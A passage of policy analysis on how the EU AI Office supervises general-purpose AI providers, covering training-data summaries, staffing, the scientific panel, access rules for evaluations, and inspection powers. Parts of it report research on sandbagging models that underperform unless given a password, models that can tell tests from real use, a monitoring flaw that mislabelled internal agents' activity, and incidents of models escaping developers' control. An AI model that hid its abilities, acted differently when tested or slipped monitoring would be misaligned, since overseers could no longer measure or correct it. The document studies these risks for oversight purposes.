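Little is public about the results. The Commission's description names no company and gives no example of a provider repeating a test or adding a safeguard because of a dialogue. The providers' side is hardly more specific. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office and the companies therefore agree that the talks went well, and both had reasons to want them to go well.

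### What providers published about their training data

One duty, the public summary of training content, produced evidence that anyone could examine. The AI Office issued the six-page template for it on 24 July 2025. In the template, providers identify themselves and the model, state where the data came from, and explain how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal material.

The template for training-data summaries leaves out a good deal. For text, a provider ticks one of only three size bands, and the top one starts at 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* gives the example of SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, which falls in the same band as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The provider also says whether it used public, licensed, scraped, user or synthetic data, but not how much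 of each. Nobody outside the company checks the answers. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a more demanding template, objected to the broad ranges in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* and found that major providers were releasing new models without meeting even this standard.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every training-content summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. They graded each on 242 measures of how clear, complete, consistent, accurate, accessible and understandable it was. Small open-source developers did well, and only the summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary using the template. That month, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission doubted whether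 leading firms were complying.

The number of published summaries then grew quickly. Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard found summaries for eleven models from seven providers. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39. It was published by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. By early December the lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and 46 models for which the lab thought one was missing.

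Part of this growth reflects new models and better searching. There is no central register, and the lab found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. Still, OpenAI, Google and xAI had no summaries using the template in January, and all three had them by August. The most likely explanation is the approaching deadline, which was backed by fines.

Maynard attributed most of the gaps to the later deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025. That deadline cannot explain the absence of the newest models on Maynard's list, such as Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship, which was released too recently to qualify. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suggested that companies were exploiting a legal grey area, because the duty applied but nobody could yet enforce it.

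The grades in the December tracker show that publishing a summary and publishing a useful one are different things. "Transparency" is the quality of the information, and "usefulness" is how easily people such as copyright holders can find, understand and act on it:

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
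| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Meta refused to sign the code but got the same grades as Anthropic, which signed it. The best summaries came from developers with a tiny fraction of the big companies' resources, so cost does not explain the pattern. But small open-source developers have less to lose by describing their data, because many of them publish it anyway.

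In August the lab listed what was missing from the summaries. No provider had named the specific websites it scraped, although the template asks for them. Most said that they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher cannot tell whether its pages were in the data. Some summaries did not make clear what the company had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain steps to filter out illegal content.

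The list of 46 missing summaries is weaker evidence than the grades, because the lab calls it preliminary and a provider may be entitled to cover several related models with one document. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a refinement of Luna, the Commission would count the two as one model, and OpenAI may not owe a second summary. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI trained the two models to settle this, and the AI Office can ask that kind of question.

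### Staff, budget and scientific advice

Although the AI Office could not yet compel answers from providers, it could use the year to build the capacity to check them later. It grew, but from a low base, and it also took on other work.

Estimates of the AI Office's total staff rose from "more than 125" on a European Commission page, to more than 140 in Virkkunen's reply to Parliament, to roughly 165 in August 2026 according to the news site Forkast. Only a few dozen of them supervise the companies that develop models with systemic risk. Virkkunen counted more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people five days before the powers took effect. The two numbers may reflect different dates or ways of counting.

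The Office has had problems with both money and hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared its budget of €46.5 million with the £100 million in initial funding that the United Kingdom gave its own AI institute. At least two of the Office's staff left for the British institute in 2025. In November of that year, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more people for the additional enforcement work that the Commission wanted to centralise in the Office and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under supervision. So even if the Office filled every post, the team that examines models would not necessarily grow much. The Office was also recruiting about 40 contract staff, with a deadline of 8 September 2026, according to Forkast.

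Pour Demain, a think tank, concluded that the projected staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, as Christoph reports. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, but the comparison is rough because supervising these models also includes work on copyright and documentation. In late September, after the powers had taken effect, the New York Times reported that limited staff and budget had hampered enforcement and that the safety unit still had only about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The newsletter also reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, considered enforcement "not on the level" he would like.

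The Commission appointed the scientific panel of independent experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for the first ten months of the duties there was no panel to send the Office a qualified alert.

The panel's 60 members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission may renew. No country may have more than three nationals on it. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and others come from public bodies, independent research organisations and civil society. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and specialists in testing models, cyberattacks and measuring computation. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. All members publish declarations of interest and sign confidentiality undertakings.

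On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI systems that improve themselves. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that members had meanwhile contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes. For an office with about 40 safety specialists, this may be the panel's most practical use, because its members know what a good answer to a technical question looks like and can help the Office ask for it. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, as Mätzler notes.

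### Was the cooperative year worth it?

The Commission had sound reasons to start gently. It had no compulsory powers to use, the code was only weeks old when the duties began, and a small office needed companies to explain their own testing before it could judge it. Christoph thinks the collaborative phase "served its purpose", which was to produce the code and the guidelines and get providers used to them, but warns that relying on informal talks after August 2026 could strain the Office's credibility. During the year, the Office also became the first regulator to which most leading developers agreed to send a risk report before each release.

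Outsiders have little evidence of whether those reports are any good. The training-data summaries are the best available test of what companies do when a duty is binding but nobody can enforce it, and most of the largest companies did badly on it until the deadline was close. The summaries are an imperfect guide to companies' other conduct that year, because publishing one exposes a company to copyright claims. A firm that delayed its summary may still have been frank about safety in a confidential dialogue.

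Critics also argue that more disclosure of the same kind would not solve the problem. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that lists of a dataset's contents leave out the practices, standards and reasoning that shaped it. Developers also decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office cannot hold companies to account for these choices because nobody requires them to disclose them as choices.

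For signatories, that goes a little too far. The model report has to justify accepting the risks and describe how the company decided to proceed, which covers part of what Martino Lena wants. But each company writes the justification against tiers it defined itself, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models while both following the code.

In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the EU should build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, including their evaluation results and use of computation, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The computation figure that normally triggers the systemic-risk duties, for example, is the company's own estimate.

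## July 2026: what access the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act left open whether the Commission could demand a model's weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, published in the Official Journal on 21 July 2026, lists weights among the kinds of access the Commission can request. It also sets rules for the outside experts who may test a model and for the proceedings that lead to a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's powers took effect.

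### What the Commission can ask for

Under Article 2, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and sets a time limit. It may also set minimum levels of performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how many requests it can handle). Many tests need thousands of runs, so a provider could spoil an evaluation by slowing down the Commission's requests, even if it refused none of them.

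The access may include:

- use of the model through an API;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone interacts with the model.

The Commission can demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the words "not limited to" allow it to demand more. The regulation does not explain "system state". The term probably covers the information a running model uses, such as its instructions and available tools, and perhaps its activations (the numbers computed inside the network as it runs).

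Article 2 does not make clear whether officials given access to a model's weights may take a copy or must work with them on the provider's machines. A decision could presumably specify either.

The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the provider must open up the elements of the model needed for those objectives. The regulation also bars the provider from imposing technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. There is no standard deadline for granting access. A provider may ask for more time if it gives reasons before its deadline passes, and the Commission weighs the request against the harm that delay might do to its investigation.

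Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test prompts might train the model on them, and the Commission would then learn very little from later tests.

Article 14(4) covers information that a provider shares in real or near-real time through an API or similar means. A feed of alerts from the provider's monitoring system would be one example. The Commission decides how the provider shares the information and for how long, and may first invite the provider to propose another method. The article is part of a set of rules on sending documents and doesn't give the Commission a right to the information itself, so the Commission would presumably have to base its demand on Article 91 or 92.

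### What the consultation changed

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The table compares the final text with the draft, using the accounts in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
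|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | A list that runs up to employee-level access | The same list, with the condition that access suits the evaluation's objectives |
| Logs of the Commission's tests | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Provider may have to disable logging |
| Real-time information | Commission sets the method | Commission sets the method and may first invite proposals |
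| Experts' past contracts with providers | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Provider's say over experts | No formal way to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words are gone, but the list of grounds is open-ended |
| Interim measures | Available before proceedings open | Unchanged |

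The Commission accepted several of industry's procedural requests but almost none of its requests on access. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the response of a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked the Commission to make APIs the preferred method and to treat access to a model as a last resort. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted weights, source code and employee-level access removed from the regulation. It argued that weights are a target for hostile states and organised crime, that regulators elsewhere tell developers to guard them closely, and that governments with weaker security might copy the demand. It also noted that the Code of Practice does not oblige signatories to give evaluators the weights.

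The security argument is serious, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. The comparison with the code is less persuasive. The code covers evaluators the provider chooses, while the Commission may need to test a model because the provider's evidence was insufficient.

BSA also asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to equipment the provider owns or controls. Many providers run their models on another company's cloud, and a model with public weights may run on thousands of machines its developer does not control. The final text does not resolve this problem, though it matters less for models with public weights because the Commission can download the weights and run them itself.

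In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported the whole access list on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for three additions: evaluations long enough for the model's complexity, published summaries of the results, and access to versions of a model without its safeguards. The final text includes none of them. The Commission may still be able to get the third, because a provider's safety staff often work with such versions and the Commission can ask for whatever access employees have.

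The logging rule also drew criticism from outside the AI industry. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) observed that inspectors normally want a record of their access. Without one, the Commission could find it harder to justify a measure based on its tests. CCIA Europe thought switching off logs would conflict with providers' cybersecurity duties. BSA suggested a logging protocol agreed by both sides, which would have met most of these concerns. The Commission can still keep its own records, but the regulation does not require it to.

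### What each kind of access can show

Much of the research behind this argument starts from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The paper distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access, in which the auditor also has access to the weights and everything computed from them. Grey-box access reveals some of this internal information. "Outside-the-box access" covers material about the model, such as documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test results. When the paper was written, external audits of the leading models were almost all black-box.

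Two years later, outsiders' access was still often black-box and at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses the outside regulator as its standard example of a black-box investigator. The July regulation gives the Commission a way to get more than black-box access.

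Black-box testing can prove that a model does something dangerous with a single example, but it is much worse at proving that a model does not. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below *p*. If *n* tests produce no failures, then (1 − *p*)^*n* must be 0.05 or less, which requires about 3/*p* tests. That is about 3,000 tests for a failure rate of one in a thousand and three billion for one in a billion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites one in a billion as typical of the assurance that engineers seek for systems capable of severe harm, and notes that no known method can demonstrate it through black-box testing alone.

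The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that can tell tests from real use by some feature that is rare in tests and common in use. If one test prompt in a million has the feature, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of including it. The evaluator would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves when the feature is present.

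A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch it. One team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models, two of which deliberately did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 hours trying to identify those two, using transcripts, prompting and probes of the models' internal activity. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging.

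The second team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The experiment was small, and models that hide abilities for their own reasons may be harder to unlock than models with a password. Even so, it shows why the type of access matters, because an evaluator who can train a model may measure its real ability without having to work out whether it was hiding anything.

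White-box access also lets an evaluator use the model's gradients, which show how each small change in the input would alter the output, to search systematically for prompts that break the safeguards. The model's internal activity can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell users what they want to hear about politics. If its internal representations contain no trace of whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence of even-handedness than any number of sample conversations.

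Some risks depend on how a company uses its model and cannot be found by examining the model alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent one staff member to work at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. The evaluator found that changing one setting made Anthropic's systems mislabel the activity of its internal AI agents, so the company was much less likely to monitor it. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

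| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| API | That the model can do something harmful, or that users can get past its safeguards | Whether a low score means inability, refusal or concealment |
| API with token probabilities and training | A closer estimate of what the model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out | Whether an improvement reveals a hidden ability or adds a new one |
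| Weights and activations | Weaknesses that prompting misses, and some evidence of what the model represents internally | What much of the internal activity means, since the methods are immature |
| Source code | Whether filters and training steps match the documentation | How the trained network will behave |
| Hosting infrastructure and system state | What the model is connected to, and whether monitoring and permissions work | Practices that leave no trace in the systems |
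| Employee-level access | How staff use and oversee the model, and what its documentation leaves out | Anything that happens after the evaluators leave |

Black-box tests remain a sensible place to start. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them the minimum for an audit, arguing that they show how a system will actually behave and carry fewer risks than deeper access. For example, giving evaluators the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal details of its architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

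One compromise is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", in which the evaluator runs almost any analysis through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Such interfaces are difficult to design because some outputs would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. But this approach would answer most of BSA's security concerns, and the regulation allows it because the Commission sets the conditions in each decision.

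The length of access matters as much as its depth. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for a Commission evaluation. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week before its release.

### A hypothetical evaluation

Suppose that a company sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. In its model report it argues that the release is acceptable because the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. It put the boundary at a score of 50% on a set of hacking exercises, and the model scored 20%. Researchers then publish results that cast doubt on this, and the scientific panel sends a qualified alert. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

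The AI Office consults the AI Board, holds a structured dialogue with the company and learns that the company ran the exercises with the model's safeguards switched on. The Commission then adopts a decision requesting 20 working days of access to the public version of the model and to a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, along with the ability to train the second version on the company's servers. The decision sets a minimum number of requests per minute, gives the company ten days to open access and requires it to stop logging the test prompts.

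The Commission appoints two experts. The company objects that one of them advised a competitor eight months earlier. The Commission has to consider such contracts, and it replaces that expert.

The public version scores 18%, mostly because it refuses. The version without refusal training scores 34%. After the experts train it on a few worked solutions to similar exercises, it scores 57%.

These results undermine the company's argument, because the model can cross the boundary the company chose. They do not show that the model had been hiding its ability, since Taylor and colleagues saw honest models improve after similar training. They also do not show that a customer could get the same result, which depends on whether the company lets customers train the model and how well it protects the weights. To find out whether the company knew its tests were too weak, the Commission would have to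 ask for internal records under Article 91.

The Commission can now request that the company reduce the risk, open proceedings for a fine if it thinks the company's own testing fell short of the state of the art, or do both.

### Who may do the testing

When the Commission appoints outside experts, Article 3 of the regulation requires it to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the scientific panel, requires each expert to declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including the circumstances of close family members.

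The Commission only has to take past contracts into account, so a recent one does not automatically exclude an expert. Uuk compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which looks back three years at jobs in the pharmaceutical industry, and the European Food Safety Authority, which asks experts to declare five years of interests. Because so few people are qualified to test advanced models, he suggested letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028 and applying stricter rules afterwards. Under both sets of rules, evaluators would be barred from taking jobs at providers for 12 months after their appointment ends.

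The final regulation has no such ban. Evaluators remain bound by the EU's professional secrecy rules, but they could leave for a competitor without reporting it. By contrast, lawyers and technical advisers who see a case file on a provider's behalf must tell the Commission if they join that provider or another company in its market within three years of the investigation.

The Commission can find experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or through ordinary public procurement. It sets the selection criteria in each call, so the regulation does not say what skills an evaluator needs. The Actuarial Association of Europe noticed this gap in the draft and wanted experts with strong statistical skills.

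CCIA Europe objected to using panel members as evaluators at all, because the panel issues the alerts that can lead to an evaluation. The concern is reasonable because a member who voted for an alert could later test the model and would have an interest in being proved right. The 2025 regulation covers only the reverse case, where an evaluation would compromise a member's current work for the panel. The Commission must then give that work to someone else.

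Providers can submit reasoned observations about an expert's independence or competence, but the Commission may dismiss an expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime.

The Commission must assess an expert's security protocols before appointing the expert, who must commit to maintaining them. CCIA Europe had also asked for a rule that experts delete what they hold once their work ends, and for limits on one expert testing several competitors. The final text contains neither, although the Commission must now consider an expert's earlier evaluations.

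### Evaluators hired by providers

The AI Office is also working on standards for the outside evaluators that providers themselves hire under the Code of Practice. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations, it proposed scoring these evaluators on qualifications and independence. In October, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reported a positive response to the proposal but also some concerns, particularly about how to score financial and managerial independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for that workshop expressly excluded the Commission's own experts. The Office may therefore end up with more detailed criteria for the evaluators providers hire than for those it appoints.

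On 27 November the Office announced another online workshop, on embedded evaluations, for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these as assessments by independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Its questions include whether a regulator should grade the evaluators, how to settle disputes over the scope of an assessment, and when a provider may delay a finding's publication or redact it.

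After METR's visit to Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how its internal agents behaved during a security incident. They could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed publicly to hosting embedded evaluators. In their paper on such assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, and that companies be able to remove only sensitive information.

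A voluntary arrangement like this can cover subjects that a single test would miss, and staff may speak more openly to evaluators they see every day. But the company can narrow the terms or end the arrangement. Article 2 lets the Commission demand similar access even if a company has not volunteered it, but only for an evaluation on one of the grounds in Article 92. The regulation sets no maximum duration, so the Commission could in principle keep evaluators in place for months. The Digital Omnibus separately addresses whether the Commission's experts could also enter the provider's offices.

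### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do so only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds on a first assessment that the provider has broken the Act. If a model were dangerous although its provider had met every duty, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

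CCIA Europe called for this provision to be removed. It argued that EU law provides for interim measures against AI systems but not against models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the law it implements. It also objected that providers had no right to be heard first, and that a ban would affect every product built on the model. Uuk considered the power indispensable because failures in a model can spread quickly to many users. He wanted it to remain available after proceedings open and to explicitly cover models already on the market. The Commission did not change its draft.

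The legal dispute is over whether Article 5(3) creates a new power or sets out an urgent procedure for an existing one. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act, which authorise the Commission to make detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines. Neither mentions interim measures. In the Commission's favour, Article 93 of the Act already allows it to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, so the Act permits something more drastic than a temporary ban. A provider banned from the EU market in this way would probably take the question to the Court of Justice.

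### The right to reply and the protection of secrets

A provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which it described as the norm in EU competition law. The response is limited to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. There is no oral hearing or independent hearing officer, although BSA pointed out that competition cases have both.

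The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file unredacted, on terms set by the Commission, and may have to read it on the Commission's premises. They must not be employees of the provider and must not pass on what they read, even to their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document from them too. The file excludes the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, so a provider may never learn how the panel decided to issue an alert.

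This arrangement matters most when a case relies on another company's evidence. If a business that builds on the provider's model complains and hands over technical records, the provider's lawyers could read them in full. Uuk warned that such businesses might also fear retaliation and asked the Commission to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default, but the final text does not do so.

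A company that submits documents may have to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a version that others can read. If it fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also decide to disclose something that a company considers secret, either because it disagrees or because it sees an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has one week to object. If it objects, the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the material. CCIA Europe considered the one-week deadline for objections too short for disputes over many documents.

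These rules protect information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has already opened. Information from an earlier evaluation falls under the general confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the Act. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish evaluation results, even in summary.

The Commission has five years to fine a provider, starting on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, on the day it stops. Any step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, including a request for documents or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a case is before the Court of Justice. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026, for example, the Commission would normally have until 1 October 2031. A request for documents in March 2030 would move the deadline to March 2035, and no further request could extend it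 beyond 1 October 2036. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

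## July 2026: binding requests and inspections in the Digital Omnibus

On 24 July 2026, three days after the rules on access to models, the Official Journal published the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave the AI Office stronger powers to investigate companies. Officials can enter a company's premises, seal its records and charge it for each day it refuses to cooperate. These powers apply only when the Office is supervising certain AI systems, such as chatbots. General-purpose models as such remain under Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act, which the omnibus did not change. But the largest model developers also sell chatbots, so the Office may learn about a model by investigating a product.

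### Which AI systems the Office supervises

The Office's sole charge of AI systems built on their developer's own model has four exceptions. The European Union left these to national authorities:

- systems related to products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide;
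- systems for the administration of justice.

For AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, it does not matter who made the model, and the four exceptions do not apply.

The Office has authority over the system's provider and over companies in the provider's group that use the system. National authorities still supervise other companies that use it, such as a bank that puts another firm's chatbot on its website.

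### Why the new powers stop short of models

Article 75a, the main new provision, gives the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority when it carries out the tasks "laid down in Article 75(1)", which lists only AI systems. The Office may inspect companies for "the tasks assigned to it under this Section", meaning the section on market surveillance, which is separate from the section on model providers. Daily penalties apply only to "operators subject to its competence pursuant to Article 75(1)".

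These qualifications matter because the Act's definition of an operator, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, includes any provider, and therefore the provider of a general-purpose model. If lawmakers had written only "operators", the Office could have argued that it may inspect a company merely because it develops such a model.

The European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, also ties the market surveillance powers to "AI systems within its remit".

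The exceptions for national authorities limit only the Office's competence over AI systems. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, wrongly described them as limits on its exclusive competence over general-purpose models.

### Simple requests and decisions

When the Office wants information about an AI system, it can send a simple request or adopt a decision. Either must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and a deadline. A simple request must also tell the company that it need not reply, but that any reply "must be correct and not misleading". A decision obliges the company to answer and must mention its right to have the Court of Justice review the decision. The two forms have different consequences:

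| | Simple request | Request by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for not answering | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for an incorrect or misleading answer | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million |
| Maximum fine for an incomplete answer | Unclear | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million |
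| Daily penalty until the company answers | No | Yes |

The higher of the two amounts applies, except to smaller companies.

The new articles conflict on incomplete answers. Under Article 75a(3), a simple request includes a warning of fines only for incorrect or misleading information, while a decision also includes one for incomplete information. But Article 75c(4) allows a fine for incomplete information in reply to "a request", without distinguishing between the two. A court would probably follow Article 75a, since it makes little sense to fine a company for leaving something out of an answer it did not have to give. The company could still be fined if the omission made the rest of the answer misleading.

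The Office can start with a simple request and put the same questions in a decision if the company does not reply or gives an inadequate reply. It can also begin with a decision, and can use either before opening an investigation. Once the company misses the deadline in a decision, the Office can impose daily penalties. A fine takes longer, because the Office must send its preliminary findings before it formally establishes the breach.

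A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face no fine for ignoring a simple request, but it could be fined up to €200 million for a misleading reply. Ignoring a decision could bring a fine of up to €600 million, plus the daily penalties. A company with something to hide might therefore prefer not to answer a simple request, although its silence would give the Office a reason to adopt a decision.

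None of this applies to requests under Article 91. A model provider must answer those, whatever form they take, and the Commission can fine it if it does not. The Commission titled its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information", and a provider cannot safely rely on Article 75a to ignore a request with that title. The provider could argue that the same Act uses this term elsewhere for requests that are voluntary to answer, and the omnibus does not settle whether that argument is right.

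### Inspections

The Office may carry out "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" of the companies whose AI systems it supervises. Its officials may:

- enter business premises, land or property in the EU;
- examine records in any medium;
- take copies;
- ask staff for explanations and record the answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

Officials could enter the Dublin office of a company that trains its models in California, but not its Californian laboratory. The text limits only the power of entry to the EU, not the power to examine records. Officials in Dublin might therefore ask to see files on an American server, and the company would probably contest the request.

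The Office must inform the national authority before an inspection, but it does not have to tell the company the subject and purpose until the inspection takes place. An earlier draft expressly allowed "announced or unannounced" inspections. The final text instead refers to the EU's 2019 law on product checks, which already provides for unannounced inspections.

If the company resists, the national authority must help the Office, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it. The judge can check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive and can ask why the Office suspects a breach, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is legal.

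The regulation gives the right of entry to "the officials of the AI Office". The Office may appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor AI systems, but the regulation does not expressly allow them to enter a company's offices. Neither officials nor experts have a right of entry for a model evaluation.

### Commitments, fines and daily penalties

As with models, the Office can make a company's commitments binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information from the company.

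The Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, charged daily, to force a company to submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a request made by decision, take corrective action or keep its commitments. The maximum is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Read literally, the second half of that phrase would allow a daily penalty of €1 billion for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. "Average daily" presumably applies to turnover as well. On that reading, the maximum is:

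0.05 × €20 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €2.7 million per day

Daily penalties would take 219 days to add up to the largest one-off fine of €600 million, so they are better suited to getting a quick answer than to punishing a company.

| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | One kind, which the provider must answer | Simple request or decision |
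| Technical access | Evaluation on set grounds, possibly including the weights | Order to give access to the system and explain it |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Order to preserve records | Not in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes |
| Binding commitments | For models with systemic risk | For any company under investigation |
| Maximum fine | 3% or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, otherwise mostly 3% or €15 million |
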